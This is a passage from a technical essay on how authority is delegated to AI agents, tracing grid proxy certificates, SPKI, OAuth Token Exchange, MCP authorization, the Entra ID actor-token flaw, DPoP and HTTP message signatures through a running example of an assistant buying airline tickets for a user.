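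Grids had reasons besides breadth to abandon proxy certificates. In *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication*, Dykstra, Altunay and colleagues (2025) write that the certificates were never widely used in industry and became increasingly difficult to support. In *WLCG Authorisation from X.509 to Tokens*, Bockelman, Ceccanti and colleagues (2020) add that researchers found certificates hard to manage, and that commercial services offered web-style logins which the grid's software couldn't easily use. Paolini (2023) reports in *Migration from X509 to tokens* that HTCondor, which many sites use to run grid jobs, dropped support for these credentials from its feature releases in October 2021. The Open Science Grid in the United States moved fully to tokens in February 2022. Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, has used tokens for all the grid jobs it starts since early 2023.

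Each of these tokens is a signed list of permissions, such as writing to one directory, and a job sends it with its request. Fermilab's tokens are valid for three hours. A storage site can check a token without contacting the issuer, as it can with a proxy certificate, and Dykstra and colleagues consider this very important at the grid's scale.

In moving to tokens, however, the physicists gave up a proxy certificate that a user could create alone and that lasted for days. A token comes from a central issuer, and Litmaath (2025) warns in *Progress in the WLCG Transition to Tokens* that cutting lifetimes from days to about an hour makes the grid much more dependent on that issuer. Dack, Agostini and colleagues (2025) report in *WLCG transition from X.509 to Tokens* that requests to exchange and refresh tokens overloaded some of the central services during a large test in February 2024. The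 ATLAS experiment afterwards settled on tokens that cover a single file but last several days, and began testing whether its data management system could issue them itself.

Dack and colleagues gave March 2026 as a tentative date for when users would no longer need certificates. By June 2026 the date had moved to 2028, according to *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC* (Litmaath, 2026). This change applies to people's certificates, and the CMS experiment expects its machines to keep using X.509 to prove their identity (Bockelman, Chauhan and colleagues, *CMS Token Transition*, 2025). TLS carried these delegations successfully for two decades. The problems came mostly from expecting each user to hold a certificate and from relying on a format that few others supported.

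### Keeping the grant separate from the identity

A different approach leaves the identity certificate unchanged and puts the grant in a second signed object. Tuecke and colleagues quote the two usual arguments for this from the standard for attribute certificates. Permissions change more often than identities, so a certificate that contains both has to expire early. The authority that certifies Alice's name is also usually not entitled to decide what her software may buy.

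An attribute certificate ties a role or permission to the holder of another certificate and contains no public key. The current profile is RFC 5755, by Farrell, Housley and Turner (2010), which replaced a version from 2002. Steve could delegate to the transfer service and the storage machines by signing attribute certificates for them, and each would keep its own identity instead of impersonating him.

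Tuecke and colleagues objected that every protocol and authorization service would need changes to handle attribute certificates, while proxy certificates work with existing TLS. They also objected that Steve would have to know in advance every party that might need a grant. Alice can't know which booking agent her assistant will pick. She could let the assistant issue attribute certificates in turn, but the attribute certificate profile recommends against such chains because they are complex to process. Attribute certificates did spread through the grids, where VOMS used them for its lists of groups and roles. VOMS needed no chain because an experiment was vouching for its own members.

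SPKI, the Simple Public Key Infrastructure, drops the identity instead. In *SPKI Certificate Theory* (1999), published as RFC 2693, Ellison, Frantz and colleagues grant permissions directly to keys. They reduce a certificate to five fields: who issues it, which key receives the permission, whether that key may pass it on, what the permission is, and when it is valid. Two certificates combine if the first one's recipient issued the second and was allowed to delegate:

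| | Issuer | Recipient | May pass it on | Permission | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's certificate | Alice's key | Assistant's key | Yes | One ticket, 400 euros | Friday |
| Assistant's certificate | Assistant's key | Booking agent's key | No | One ticket, 390 euros | Thursday |
| Combined | Alice's key | Booking agent's key | No | One ticket, 390 euros | Thursday |

The airline needs no certification authority here. It only has to know that Alice's key may charge her account, which it could record when she opens the account. The combined row leaves out the assistant, so an airline that wants a record of the intermediary has to keep the original certificates.

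SPKI handles Alice's order more neatly than either X.509 scheme, but it remained experimental, and mainstream TLS software did not adopt it. Some tokens still use the idea, letting a holder narrow the authority they carry without asking the issuer.

A third approach, RFC 5878 (Brown and Housley, 2010), adds authorization data to the TLS handshake. The client and server first agree on a format. One side then sends either attribute certificates or signed statements in SAML format in an extra handshake message. The agent could therefore keep an ordinary certificate and present Alice's grant alongside it. RFC 5878 was another experimental specification that never came into general use, and TLS 1.3 retired the handshake message it depends on. It would also have had the same timing problem as proxy certificates, because the grant still arrives before the order.

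### A certificate with Alice's signature inside

AI agents have revived interest in putting delegation into certificates. *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) proposes a certificate that contains an agent's identifier, its owner and the scope of its authority. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one that contains an agent's capabilities, its owner and limits on delegation.

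Wei (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3*, goes further by requiring the principal to sign too. This August 2026 draft is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, and is not a standard. Wei reports a working implementation but has not yet published the code. Wei has also filed patent applications on related technology.

In Wei's design, Alice signs a record containing the agent's identifier, her own identifier, a hash of her public key, the permitted actions ("capabilities"), any constraints, a reason, a lifetime, the time, and a random number. A certification authority checks the record and includes it, with her signature, in the certificate it issues to the agent. This answers the second argument for separating permissions from identity, because the authority vouches for the agent's key and Alice vouches for the grant.

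But the record Alice signs does not include the agent's public key, as a proxy certificate does. It identifies the agent only as "agent-1", so the airline has to trust the authority to say which key belongs to agent-1. If the authority made a mistake or an attacker controlled it, it could put Alice's genuine signature into a certificate for somebody else's key. The random number doesn't prevent this, because the authority itself has to check it for reuse.

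The draft has two modes. In *authorized* mode, the default, the agent acts under its own identity, and the log records the agent as the actor and Alice as the person who authorized it. In *representative* mode, the log records Alice as the actor and the agent as the executor. Both count as delegation, and they differ mainly in whose action it is and when permissions are checked.

Alice's own certificate lists what she may grant, and the agent's certificate lists what it may do. An action has to be in both:

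P_effective = P_grants ∩ C_agent

This is the same intersection rule that proxy certificates use. In one of Wei's examples, a principal may grant access to 1,000 database rows. An agent whose certificate allows 100 gets 100, and a certificate that allows 5,000 is invalid for that permission. In authorized mode, the authority makes this comparison once, when it issues the certificate, so later changes to Alice's grants don't affect the certificate. In representative mode, the airline repeats the comparison for each operation, but it reads Alice's grants from a certificate that the agent normally supplies. If Alice gets a new certificate with fewer grants and the same key, the agent could keep presenting the old one until it expires or the airline learns that it has been revoked.

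Wei defines how to encode permissions but leaves their meaning to outside schemes, so the 400-euro ceiling again depends on a vocabulary that Alice and the airline share. It also matters whether Alice writes the ceiling as a required capability or as a constraint. The airline must refuse the request if it doesn't recognize a required capability. If it doesn't recognize a type of constraint, by default it logs a warning and carries on, so the ceiling would have no effect.

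No certificate may last longer than 24 hours (86,400 seconds). If Alice gives her instruction on Monday, the agent needs several certificates to keep working until Friday. Each requires a new signature from her, because the authority won't accept the same random number twice. Wei mentions automatic renewal, but that requires keeping something online that can use Alice's private key. Lampson and colleagues had the same problem with their 30-minute delegations.

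The draft recommends that principals delegate directly to a single agent. It permits one further step, which is just enough to cover Alice's assistant and the booking agent, but advises against longer chains because they make responsibility hard to assign. It also discusses a looser consumer model in which low-risk operations may omit the principal's signature. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's format, which makes the signature mandatory. Alice is a consumer, and without her signature the airline would again have to take the agent's word.

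### If the airline ignores the extension

Wei requires the extension to be non-critical, whereas Tuecke and colleagues made theirs critical. Software that doesn't recognize Wei's extension can skip it and treat the certificate as an ordinary one. This makes the design much easier to introduce, since an agent can use the same certificate with every server.

Suppose the airline's server skips the delegation. It validates the certificate and authenticates the booking agent, but it establishes nothing about Alice and gets no indication that it missed anything. If the agent has no rights of its own with the airline, the server refuses the order, which is inconvenient but safe. If the agent has a general account for buying tickets, the server accepts the order at any price the account allows, even though the certificate contains Alice's signed limit of 400 euros. By contrast, a server that wasn't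 prepared for proxy certificates would have rejected one outright.

Wei proposes configuring the relying party to require the extension. That works for airlines that adopt the scheme, but it gives Alice no protection at the others. If her limit matters, the agent's own rights at an airline should not exceed what she granted.

### One certificate per grant

A separate certificate for each grant would stop Alice's permission from covering Bob's order. Whether that is affordable for a travel assistant with 10,000 users depends mainly on how many grants they make. The rates below are simple averages under three assumptions:

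| Pattern of use | Certificates a day | Average per second |
|---|---|---|
| One grant per user, valid for a day | 10,000 | 0.12 |
| One grant per user, renewed every hour | 240,000 | 2.8 |
| 100 separate grants per user | 1,000,000 | 11.6 |

If a booking agent needs its own certificate under each grant, the figures double. Even 23 certificates a second is a modest load, because a single processor core can make thousands of elliptic-curve signatures a second. Issuing tokens takes similar work, and Dack and colleagues report that a WLCG server issued 900 a second, a rate they think database storage may have limited. In Wei's design the authority also has to store each 32-byte random number, which at 10,000 a day is about 117 megabytes a year.

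Grid operators did find it worthwhile to issue fewer credentials. Bockelman and colleagues estimate that CMS would need over 6 million tokens a day if it issued a set for each file transfer, but about 40,000 if each set covered a whole dataset for a week. However, a thief would then get a dataset instead of a file. An assistant that bundled several of Alice's purchases into one certificate would make the same trade-off.

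Connections use more resources than signatures. Each certificate needs its own connection, so a million grants a day require a million handshakes. A new connection typically takes two network round trips before the agent can send its first order. Wei recommends keeping certificates for the handshake under 8 kilobytes, so a million of them could take up to 8 gigabytes a day, mostly to accompany orders of a few hundred bytes. An airline could handle this, but it would have to set up a new connection each time somebody wanted to buy something.

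The users are the hardest part to scale. All 10,000 would need a certified private key, a safe place to keep it, and software that signs grants with it, and physicists had trouble managing less than that. Tuecke and colleagues describe an alternative in which a central repository holds everyone's keys and signs a proxy certificate on a user's behalf when the user logs in with a password. They caution that anyone who breaks into the repository can sign for all its users. Under this arrangement, Alice no longer signs anything herself but logs in to a service that records what she agreed to and issues a credential to her agent. Such a service could just as well issue a token that the agent sends with each request, over whatever connection it already has.

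## Issuing a token that names both the person and the agent

Most services of this kind use OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the web's "allow this app to see your calendar" screens. Its central component is the authorization server, which records a principal's consent and issues access tokens. An access token is a credential that an agent sends with a request to show the relying party what the agent may do. Suppose for now that Alice's travel assistant buys from the airline without a booking agent in between.

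### An ordinary grant

In OAuth's terms the assistant is a *client*. It normally registers with the authorization server beforehand, receives a client ID, and tells the server where to send users back. On Monday, while Alice is still online, the grant goes like this:

1. The assistant makes up a random secret and sends Alice's browser to the authorization server. The request contains the assistant's client ID, the permission it wants, the service it wants to use, and a digest of the secret.
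2. Alice logs in at the authorization server, so the assistant never handles her password. The server shows her the request and she agrees.
3. The server sends her browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code.
4. The assistant sends the code and the secret directly to the server. The server checks the secret against the digest and returns an access token.
5. The assistant includes the token in every request to the airline.

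The code keeps the token out of Alice's browser, where addresses end up in histories and logs. Someone who copies the code from there can't use it without the secret.

The token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named fields called claims. The airline checks the token's signature and expiry time, then its scope and audience. The scope is the actions the token permits, usually written as a short string such as "tickets:buy". Such a string doesn't hold details like a 400-euro ceiling, but OAuth also has a structured format for them. The audience is the service that should accept the token. If a hotel and the airline trust the same authorization server, the audience check stops a dishonest hotel from buying airline tickets with a token that the assistant sent to the hotel.

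Alice has to be present for step 2 but not afterwards. The server can also give the assistant a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes continued access while the user is offline as a key requirement behind OAuth 2.0. The authorization server does the job that Lampson and colleagues sketched for a trusted program that renews delegations after the user logs out.

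The tradeoff is that the airline no longer receives Alice's signature. A proxy certificate can be traced back to her own key, but an access token contains only the authorization server's statement that she agreed. A break-in at that server would be as serious as one at a central key repository.

### Trading two tokens for one

Token Exchange, the OAuth standard by Jones and colleagues, lets a client trade tokens for a new one. The client sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents the party whose authority it is asking to use, and optionally an *actor token*, which represents the party that will act. It can also request an audience and scope for the new token. The server validates the tokens, applies its policy, and either issues a new token or refuses. In the standard's main example, a front-end service trades a user's access token for one that works at a single back-end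 service for one minute.

If the assistant sends only a subject token for Alice, it can get an impersonation token at most. If it sends its own actor token as well, the server can issue a delegation token, though the server's policy decides. For a purchase on Thursday the two might contain the following:

| Claim | Meaning | Impersonation token | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss | Issuer | login.example | login.example |
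| sub | Whose authority | alice | alice |
| aud | Audience | airline.example | airline.example |
| scope | Permitted actions | tickets:buy | tickets:buy |
| exp | Expiry | Thursday, 15:00 | Thursday, 15:00 |
| act | Who is acting | (absent) | {"sub": "travel-assistant"} |

The airline can log "Alice bought a ticket for 380 euros" if the token names only Alice, and "travel-assistant bought a ticket for Alice for 380 euros" if it also names the assistant. With the second kind of token, the airline can also block the assistant without blocking Alice, or let agents buy tickets but not change the email address on an account.

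Some access tokens include a *client_id* claim, which identifies the client that requested the token. Even in the first case, this could suggest to the airline that an agent was involved. But a client can also be an ordinary booking app in which Alice presses the buttons herself, so the claim doesn't establish that software was acting for her. The actor claim, *act*, does establish this, and it can also contain earlier actors, nested one inside another, when authority has passed through several actors.

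Lampson and colleagues required both Alice and the assistant to agree before the assistant could act as *T for Alice*. In Token Exchange, the assistant's part is to present its actor token. For Alice's part the standard offers *may_act*, an optional claim in the subject token that identifies who may act for her. If her subject token contains

"may_act": {"sub": "travel-assistant"}

and a different program steals it and presents its own actor token, the server can see the mismatch and refuse.

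But *may_act* contains only an identity. Jones and colleagues rule out an expiry time or audience inside it, so it can't limit the assistant to acting until Friday and only at this airline. If the claim is absent, the server applies its own policy. The exchange also has no consent screen, so an *act* claim shows that the server allowed the assistant to act for Alice, but not that she approved this purchase.

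The standard also has no counterpart to the intersection rule for proxy certificates. The authorization server decides how much of the old token's scope to carry over. Clients can easily ask for too much, because a request for several scopes at several services covers every combination. Suppose the assistant wants to buy a ticket from the airline and look up past stays at a hotel. If it requests "buy" and "read-history" at both services, it asks for four permissions, including one to buy hotel rooms.

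Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the client, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for other tokens. The issued token needs protection too, because it is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds a copy. Unless the server ties the token to a key, the airline would log a thief's purchase as the assistant's.

### A valid token for the wrong organization

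A flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud login service, shows why the relying party has to check that the parts of such a credential belong together. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found the flaw in July 2025 and described it that September in *One Token to Rule Them All*. Entra ID gives each organization a separate set of accounts, called a tenant. With a token from a test tenant, Mollema could act as any user, including administrators, in almost any other tenant.

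The attack used undocumented credentials called actor tokens, which Microsoft's services used among themselves. When Exchange, the email service, needed to do something for a user at another Microsoft service, it went through these steps:

1. Exchange obtained a signed actor token from an older Microsoft token service. The token identified Exchange and the tenant, and lasted 24 hours.
2. Exchange wrote a second token containing the user's internal number and the tenant's ID, and put the actor token inside it. Nobody signed this outer token.
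3. The other service verified the signature on the inner token, then carried out the request as the user identified in the outer one.

Even when this worked as designed, a single actor token let Exchange act as anyone in the tenant for a day, whether or not that person had requested anything. The flaw was that Azure AD Graph, an older interface for reading and changing an organization's accounts, did not check that the tenant in the outer token was the one where the actor token originated. Mollema requested an actor token in the test tenant and wrote another tenant's ID and one of its users' numbers into the outer token, which Azure AD Graph accepted. Tenant IDs are public, and attackers could guess the user numbers or read them from guest accounts.

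The signature on the actor token was genuine. In the notation, Microsoft's token service had authorized Exchange to speak for the users of tenant A, but Azure AD Graph accepted the token as authority to speak for the users of tenant B.

Victims would have had trouble noticing the impersonation. According to Mollema, Microsoft created no log entry when it issued actor tokens, and Azure AD Graph gave customers no log of reads. The audit log did record changes, but it listed the impersonated administrator as the initiator, alongside Exchange's name.

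Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. In August the company also stopped applications from requesting actor tokens for Azure AD Graph. In its advisory, CVE-2025-55241, Microsoft gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and told customers they didn't need to do anything. It reported finding no sign of abuse in its internal records.

A signed token from Token Exchange is safer in one respect, because a single signature covers both *sub* and *act*, so the assistant can't replace Alice with Bob. But an airline that accepts tokens from several authorization servers could still mistake one user for another, because "alice" at one server may be a different person from "alice" at another. The airline therefore has to read *iss* and *sub* together, and reject a server's tokens for any account that the server has no authority over.

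### A delegation that the user signs

In both Token Exchange and Microsoft's scheme, the relying party depends on an issuer for its evidence about the user. South and colleagues propose having the user sign the delegation. Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth in which an OpenID provider vouches for who a user is. It has three tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from the OpenID provider and is the same one that people's everyday logins already use.
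- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It can be a bare identifier, or it can include documentation, capabilities and known limitations.
- The delegation token authorizes the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their digests, along with limits and an expiry time. It can also contain an address where services report what the agent did.

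Alice would log in to her OpenID provider, register the assistant there (its vendor could do this automatically), and sign a delegation token. The airline would check all three tokens and confirm that the delegation token refers to the other two. If someone attached her delegation token to another agent's ID token, the digests wouldn't match. Wei's certificate, in which Alice signs only the label "agent-1", lacks this protection.

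To illustrate the use of the agent-ID token, South and colleagues imagine a physician's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal shows it everything, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received a token listing the agent's limits, it could have asked for a human to review the video.

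The difficulty is Alice's signature. An ordinary ID token doesn't contain the user's public key, so the airline needs another trustworthy way to get hers. Alice also has to manage a private key, as the physicists did. The paper describes what the delegation token contains but leaves these details open.

South and colleagues are also wary of limits written in plain language, because phrases like "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a language model translate the user's instruction into formal rules about which resources the agent may use, and that the user approve the rules. Ordinary software can then enforce them even if someone tricks the agent. For flight purchases, they recommend authorizing the agent at particular booking services that store the card and enforce a spending limit, rather than putting card details in the prompt. If Alice approved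 a mistranslation without noticing, it would still become a rule, and South and colleagues say the translation step needs testing.

### How MCP uses OAuth

Agents commonly call tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so many agents use OAuth the way its rules specify. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), from the July 28 release, treats the program that calls a tool as an OAuth client and the MCP server that offers the tool as the relying party. Authorization is optional in MCP, but servers reached over HTTP should follow these rules if they use it.

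Suppose the booking company offers its service as an MCP server. The travel assistant sends a request without a token, and the server rejects it and returns a pointer to its authorization server and, ideally, the required scope. The assistant then goes through the ordinary authorization code grant with Alice. It must identify the MCP server the token is for, both when it sends her to the authorization server and when it redeems the code.

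When Alice's browser returns with the code, the assistant has to consider which authorization server the code came from. Otherwise, an assistant that deals with many servers could send one server's code to another. If the response identifies its issuer, the assistant must compare that with the issuer it recorded beforehand. If the response doesn't identify its issuer, the assistant must reject it if the server had advertised that it would include this information. If the server hadn't, the assistant may continue, which is a gap that a later revision should close.

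The MCP server must check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it, and must not accept or pass on tokens meant for other services. If the token's scope is too narrow for a request, the server responds with the scope the request needs, and the assistant should ask for a new token that covers both the old and the new scopes. This saves Alice from approving the same thing repeatedly, but permissions accumulate. An assistant that once needed "tickets:cancel" keeps requesting it even when it is only buying tickets.

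The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes the July changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice, not new concepts. It lists the parties in a typical deployment: a user, a host application, clients, servers, authorization servers, and "downstream resources" such as databases and other companies' services. The rules cover the step from client to server in detail but cover the other steps much less.

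In Alice's case, the downstream resource is the airline. The booking company's MCP server can't forward the token it received, so it needs a different one for the airline. Token Exchange could provide it, but the MCP rules don't build on that standard. If the booking company uses its own airline account instead, it acts for Alice under its own authority, as Hardy's compiler did for its users, and the airline learns nothing about her.

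The rules also don't require a token to identify the agent separately from the user. Alice consents to an application, and the MCP server may be unable to tell whether she pressed a button or a language model decided to make the call. MCP servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should not use these rules. They take credentials from their environment instead, and the credential could well be Alice's key.

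### Four proposals with three names

Several groups are working on what MCP leaves open. Two of the proposals are called AAuth, and Flanagan (2026) tries to distinguish them in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that describes AIMS, the AI (or Agent) Identity Management System, which treats agents as workloads and combines existing standards. Workload identity establishes which software is calling, and the OAuth family of standards handles what it may do. The draft proposes best practices and no new protocol, but it also aims to find gaps in the current standards. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, has adopted the draft, which means the group has agreed to develop it, not that it is a standard.

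*Workload Authorization Grant* addresses a narrower problem. A company that hosts thousands of agents can't expect an administrator at every airline to register each one. In this draft, Campbell (2026) and colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta and Defakto Security propose that the hosting platform sign a statement identifying one agent. An administrator configures the airline's authorization server once to trust the platform, and the agent can then exchange its signed statement for an access token. The airline's own policy determines what the agent may do.

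This covers only agents acting on their own behalf, not for a user, although the grant is intended to work with delegation schemes in which the agent is the actor. It could therefore help establish who belongs in an *act* claim, but it provides no evidence about Alice. The November draft says it is exploratory and doesn't describe a shipped design. Anthropic has since enabled beta support for it, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials*.

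*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) extends OAuth to agents that people reach by phone or text message, where there is no browser to show a consent page. Instead, the agent collects identifying information from the user and uses it to obtain a token. The method's security therefore depends partly on how hard it is for a stranger to supply the same information. The draft expired in April 2026.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes the other AAuth, a new protocol by the editor of the original OAuth 2.0 standard. Every agent has its own key and signs every request. Alice chooses a *person server* to represent her. When the assistant asks the airline for access, the airline returns a signed description of the access required. The assistant takes this to the person server, which gets Alice's consent and issues a token for the airline.

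Despite these signatures, the airline may not learn which agent it is dealing with. Hardt defines five modes of access, and in the three that rely on a person server, no token that the airline reads contains the agent's identifier. The airline can recognize the key that signed the request and knows that an agent is acting for Alice, but it can't tell whose software the agent is. It sees both identities only in the mode where the agent presents its own token and the airline handles Alice's login itself.

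| Proposal | How the user's authority reaches the service | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Existing OAuth standards | Adopted by the IETF's WIMSE group |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Out of scope | Individual draft, November 2026 |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | A token obtained with details given by phone or text | Individual draft, expired |
| AAuth (Hardt) | A token from a server that the user chooses, or the service's own login | Individual draft, September 2026; input to OpenID Foundation work |

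### Whether to reuse OAuth

In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, people involved in AIMS argue for reusing existing standards. They saw proposal after proposal reinvent token formats and credential lifecycles that already worked at a very large scale, and they argue that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." What happened to proxy certificates supports their view.

Hardt replies that agents break OAuth's assumptions. The IETF's OAuth working group is itself unsure about some of them. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group held a series of meetings in September 2026 on whether long-standing assumptions still hold as software acts with less human involvement.

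One assumption is that a human is present. This is only partly a problem, since Alice can consent on Monday and a refresh token can keep the grant active until Friday. But on Thursday the assistant might find a cheaper ticket at an airline with a different authorization server, where it has no grant, while Alice is offline. Hardt's person server can compare the new request with a "mission", a description of the task that Alice approved earlier. This is more flexible than a consent screen, but a person or another AI agent still has to decide whether the new airline falls within what Alice wanted. If the person server prompts her each time, she may start approving requests without reading them, a risk that South and colleagues call prompt fatigue.

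OAuth also assumes a registered client. Hardt points out that GitHub doesn't recognize a client ID issued by Google, and that MCP had to let agents register automatically, which gave the same agent a different ID at every server. The July 2026 rules have weakened this objection by deprecating automatic registration in favor of client IDs that are web addresses, from which any authorization server can fetch the client's details. An assistant can now use one ID everywhere while still using OAuth. That ID still identifies an application, whereas Hardt's proposal gives every running agent its own identity.

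The assumption of a single hop is harder to defend. An ordinary grant involves one client and one service, but Alice's order passes through the assistant and the booking agent. Token Exchange can record both agents, provided the booking agent finds an authorization server that recognizes Alice's grant and issues tokens the airline accepts. A single company usually has such a server, but when a travel startup, a booking company and an airline are involved, somebody has to set up the necessary trust first. In Hardt's design, the person server deals with the airline's authorization server, so the agent doesn't have to find one, but the two servers must still trust each other.

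When Alice's assistant buys from an airline it already works with, OAuth with an actor claim meets most of her needs, and the airline probably runs much of the software already. The case for a new protocol is stronger when an agent first contacts a service after its principal has gone offline. Hardt's complaint that a stolen token gives a thief full access is true of the bearer tokens that MCP's rules require, but OAuth can also issue tokens that work only with a particular key.

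## Tying a token to the key that may use it

On Thursday, the travel assistant holds a delegation token that lets it buy airline tickets for Alice until 15:00. At noon a thief copies the token. If it is a bearer token, the airline will accept it from the thief's computer, so the thief can buy tickets in Alice's name for three hours.

TLS encrypts the token on its way to the airline, so the thief has to get it at one end. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues list past leaks, including Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read the memory of TLS servers. The relying party can also be the thief, because the client has to send it the token. The audience check should stop a hotel from using the token at the airline, but Fett and colleagues report that audience restrictions are too cumbersome for many deployments.

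A sender-constrained token works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. The key stays with the assistant, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. But someone with access to detailed logs could copy a complete request, including its headers, and an intruder could run code on the assistant's machine.

### Putting the certificate's hash in the token

One way to prove possession of the key is mutual TLS. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues define this method in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, published as RFC 8705:

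1. The assistant connects to the authorization server over mutual TLS and requests a token.
2. The server computes a SHA-256 hash of the assistant's certificate and puts it in the token, in a claim called *cnf* (for "confirmation").
3. The assistant connects to the airline over mutual TLS with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The airline gets the client's certificate from its TLS software, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it must reject the request.

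A thief who steals the token can also copy the certificate, which is public, but can't sign the handshake without the private key. Replaying a complete recorded request doesn't work either, because the client proves it holds the key during the handshake. An intruder on the assistant's machine can still use the key there, or copy it elsewhere if it is stored in an ordinary file.

TLS does much less here than in the schemes that put the delegation in the certificate. The certificate only has to show that the sender is the party that received the token, so the airline doesn't need to check who issued the certificate and can accept one that the assistant signed itself. This approach also solves the problem of shared connections, because the assistant can send Alice's order and Bob's over the same connection, each with its own token. Both tokens can contain the same certificate hash, so an assistant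 with 10,000 users needs 10,000 tokens but only one key.

The method also requires the airline to request the certificate during the handshake, before it has seen a token, so the airline must decide in advance which of its addresses require mutual TLS. Web browsers typically respond to this request by asking the user to pick a certificate, so Campbell and colleagues suggest separate addresses for clients that use mutual TLS. The hash covers the whole certificate, so replacing the certificate invalidates the token. An agent that gets a new workload certificate every hour would also need new tokens every hour.

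If a reverse proxy terminates the TLS connection, it has to forward the certificate to the airline's application. RFC 8705 does not specify how, but the Client-Cert header can carry the certificate.

### A signed proof with every request

DPoP, published as RFC 9449, puts the proof in the HTTP request instead. The assistant generates a key pair and needs no certificate. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token, and the assistant then sends a freshly signed JWT, called a DPoP proof, with each request. For Alice's order it might contain the following:

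| Field | Content | What the airline does with it |
|---|---|---|
| jwk | The assistant's public key | Verifies the signature, and compares the key's hash with the one in the token |
| htm | POST | Compares it with the request's method |
| htu | https://airline.example/orders | Compares it with the request's address, ignoring any query string |
| iat | Thursday, 12:00:05 | Rejects the proof if it is too old |
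| jti | A random identifier | Can use it to recognize a repeat |
| ath | A hash of the access token | Compares it with the token in the request |

The last field, *ath*, matters when an agent has many users. Suppose the assistant uses one key for both Alice's and Bob's tokens. Without *ath*, someone who captured a proof from Alice's order could send it with Bob's token.

A thief who has only the token can't make a proof, but one who has a complete request can resend it to the same address until the proof expires. Fett and colleagues recommend a limit of seconds or minutes. The airline can also record each proof's identifier and reject repeats. This works well on one server but is harder when many servers answer at one address without sharing their records.

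The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which normally contains the passenger's name, the flight and the price. Fett and colleagues left it out to keep DPoP simple, and rely on TLS to protect the body. But that protection ends at the reverse proxy, so an attacker who controls the proxy can change the passenger's name and forward the order with a valid token and proof. Certificate-bound tokens have the same weakness.

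An intruder on the assistant's machine may be unable to copy the key if it is stored in hardware that doesn't release it, but can still have the assistant sign proofs dated in the future and use them elsewhere with the token. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a monitored office computer and uses them later on another machine. To prevent this, a server can send clients an unpredictable value, called a nonce, and require it in every proof, so that nobody can prepare a valid proof before the server has chosen the nonce.

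DPoP also gives no protection at a service that doesn't support it. The service would probably accept the stolen token as an ordinary bearer token, because JWT rules require it to ignore claims it doesn't recognize. Wei's non-critical certificate extension has the same trade-off. A service that supports both bearer and DPoP tokens must reject a DPoP token that arrives without a proof.

### Signing the order itself

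*HTTP Message Signatures*, RFC 9421 (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), is a more general standard that lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. It allows for intermediaries that change some parts of a message on the way. To protect the body, the sender puts a hash of it in a header called Content-Digest and signs that header. If the assistant does this, and the airline's application checks both the signature and the hash, even the airline's own proxy can't change the passenger's name unnoticed.

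The signature could also settle the dispute over whether the price was 380 or 580 euros, which a TLS recording couldn't, because an outsider can check which price the agent's key signed.

RFC 9421 doesn't connect a signature to an access token. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann et al., 2026) proposes doing so by binding the token to the key that signs the requests. The July 2026 draft is an individual submission.

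### How websites recognize bots

The best-known use of these signatures for agents is Web Bot Auth, which helps websites recognize automated visitors. Sites have traditionally identified bots by their network address and the name in their User-Agent header. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) points out that anyone can copy the name, and that cloud providers share addresses between customers and reassign them.

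Meunier and Major (2026) specify the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The bot's operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The bot signs its requests and includes that address in the Signature-Agent header. The site fetches the keys, usually keeping a copy for later requests, and checks the signature. It can then limit or block requests based on the address where it found the key.

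The site has to look up the key and the address together. If it looks up only the key, a bot could sign with its own key while giving a well-known company's address, and the site would attribute the request to that company. Azure AD Graph had a similar flaw in how it handled actor tokens.

A Web Bot Auth signature has to cover only the site's name and the Signature-Agent entry. Anyone who captures such a signature can use it at that site with any method, path or body until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. According to Rijo, Cloudflare, which checks these signatures for the sites on its network, suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for replays. That may be adequate for reading public pages, but the signature on a ticket order should also cover the method, path, body and a nonce that the airline accepts only once.

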